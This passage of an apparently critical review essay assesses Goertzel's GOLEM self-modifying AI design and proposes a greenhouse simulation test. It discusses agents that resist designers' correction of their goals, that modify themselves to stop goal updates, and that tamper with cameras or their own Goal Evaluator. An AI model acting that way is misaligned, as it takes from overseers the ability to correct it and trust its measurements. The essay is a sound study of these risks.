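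Whether GOLEM is realistic or ignorant depends on the Predictor. A realistic system has to predict what its successors will do after further changes. At first, the Repository contains few or no self-changes, so the Tester has little evidence for choosing a Predictor that can predict their effects. GOLEM could therefore be ignorant when it makes its first changes, which set the direction for the rest.

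The theorem about realistic agents doesn't cover GOLEM directly. Everitt and colleagues assume that the utility function ignores the record of self-modifications, while GOLEM's goal includes preserving its fixed parts. The theorem also assumes an agent that knows what each self-modification will do and always picks the best option. GOLEM relies on estimates and an imperfect search, so it can choose a harmful change that an ideal agent would reject. The theorem therefore doesn't justify removing the preservation subgoal from GOLEM, even though it shows that an ideal realistic agent doesn't need one.

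Everitt and colleagues also describe two problems with realistic agents that apply here. A realistic agent resists correction, so it will try to stop its designers from fixing a goal they got wrong. If its utility function is supposed to change as it learns, it also has a reason to modify itself so that it stops learning. Goertzel wanted the system to keep its goals, but he also wanted a Goal Evaluator to update them. If the system scores possible futures by its current goals, it may try to prevent those updates.

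### The case for the design

Some of these objections are too demanding. Every powerful AI system needs some way to tell good futures from bad ones, so GOLEM's dependence on a Goal Evaluator doesn't make it worse than other designs. GOLEM at least puts that problem in one component that people can inspect. Goertzel proposed starting with proofs about systems that have some fixed structure and relaxing the restrictions later, which is a sensible approach.

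GOLEM also avoids some of the Gödel machine's difficulties. It can use ordinary heuristic search, and it doesn't run into the Löbian obstacle because it accepts changes based on estimates and keeps its Metaprogram fixed. Goertzel called the Gödel machine "obviously infeasible", though he admitted it wasn't clear how strong the assumptions about heuristic search would have to be for an interesting theorem.

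A defender can also weaken the conclusion. Goertzel quotes Yudkowsky's view that such a proof needn't show that the outcome in the physical world will be good, only that the AI will try to maximise its goal given its beliefs, and will preserve this property as it changes. The covered cameras then count as a mistake about the world rather than a loss of the goal. This helps with ordinary prediction errors but not with errors about the fixed parts, because a system that wrongly believes a change is harmless can destroy the property it was trying to preserve.

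The design also doesn't have to work forever. When a reader objected that systems with inflexible goals will inevitably fail in a changing world, Goertzel answered that he was interested in the medium term, and that giving people time to adapt gradually would be enough. On this view, GOLEM's restrictions could be useful for systems of modest ability, which can't easily bribe an operator or build a rival. This defence seems right to me for a cautious research architecture, but it means giving up the radical improvement that Goertzel promises in GOLEM's subtitle.

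### Has anyone built it?

Nobody seems to have published an implementation of GOLEM since 2014, and Goertzel has moved on to other ways of keeping goals stable. In his 2024 paper, he proposes "metagoals", goals about how a system should manage its goals. Some of them rest on the Contraction Mapping Theorem. If each round of changes brings any two possible goal systems closer together by at least a fixed proportion, repeated rounds lead to a single stable one. But the stable goal system needn't be the original one. For example, the rule "multiply by 0.9 and add 1" is a contraction, and applying it repeatedly to 0 gives numbers that approach 10. Goertzel describes the paper's proofs as rough sketches.

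The existing software closest to GOLEM is OmegaClaw, a self-modifying agent from Goertzel's Hyperon project. Goertzel's *Wild Times in the AGI Lab* describes an OmegaClaw agent that read a mathematical paper about honesty, applied it to its own past behaviour and modified itself as a result. This is a developer's account of one episode. OmegaClaw also isn't an implementation of GOLEM. Goertzel writes in a July 2026 post, *Goals That Grow Back*, that a goal in OmegaClaw is spread throughout the agent's long-term memory, whereas GOLEM keeps its goal in a separate component.

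The same post contains another criticism that applies to GOLEM. Goertzel argues that a perfect gate controls only the changes a system chooses, so values can still be lost through forgetting, data corruption or unnoticed tampering. He wants systems that can regrow a damaged goal from related memories, and a gate that allows a change only if repair can keep up with the disruption. GOLEM's specification has no repair process. One reader pointed out that regrowth might also undo a deliberate correction if the system treats every departure from its goal as damage.

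Goertzel suggests a test that needs few resources. Researchers would copy an agent into an isolated environment, delete its explicit statement of a goal, and measure whether and how fast the goal returns. He wrote that experiments would follow soon. Those experiments would provide evidence about OmegaClaw, but little about GOLEM.

### The verdict

The specification shows that the Metaprogram chooses each new Operating Program by its expected score, and that the fixed parts don't limit how complex the rest can be. Neither fact implies that the system keeps its goal.

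The claim that GOLEM preserves its goal depends on premises 1 to 4 and 6. Goertzel states only part of what those premises require. The claim about wireheading also requires the Predictor to forecast the world and not just the system's records of it. Everitt and colleagues' theorem supports scoring futures by the present goal, but GOLEM doesn't meet the theorem's assumptions.

The claims that the system would become radically more intelligent, and that it would be beneficial, are unsupported. So is the assumption that backtesting will find Predictors that can foresee tampering.

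The design is worth a small trial but is not ready to wrap around a highly capable AI. Before a second review, the author should specify who can write to the Repository, how the Goal Evaluator reads the output of a new Predictor, how heavily it penalises damage to the fixed parts, and whether the Predictor accounts for later self-changes.

The easiest experiment that could change this verdict would test premise 4, and it doesn't require a self-modifying system. Researchers could simulate a greenhouse, record 10,000 hours in which no program tampers with anything, and train 50 Predictors on part of the record. The Tester would rate them on the rest. The researchers would then give the highest-rated Predictor 100 pairs of new programs. In each pair, one program grows tomatoes without tampering, and the other grows fewer but covers the cameras or alters the Goal Evaluator. The researchers would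 run both programs in the simulator to see what each does.

If the Predictor never gives the tampering program the higher expected score, its true error rate on such pairs is probably below 3%, and premise 4 would have some support in simple worlds. If it gives that program the higher score in more than 10 pairs, the goal-preservation argument fails for Predictors of this kind. The researchers should set these thresholds in advance. They should also run the same pairs on the Predictors that the Tester rated lowest, because if those do equally well, the Tester isn't helping. Two people could probably finish the work in a few weeks on one computer.

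The researchers might be able to repair a failure by adding a few recorded cases of tampering to the Repository and retraining the Predictors. They could then repeat the test with kinds of tampering that the records don't include. If the Predictors avoid only the recorded kinds, GOLEM's designers would have to think of every important kind of tampering in advance.
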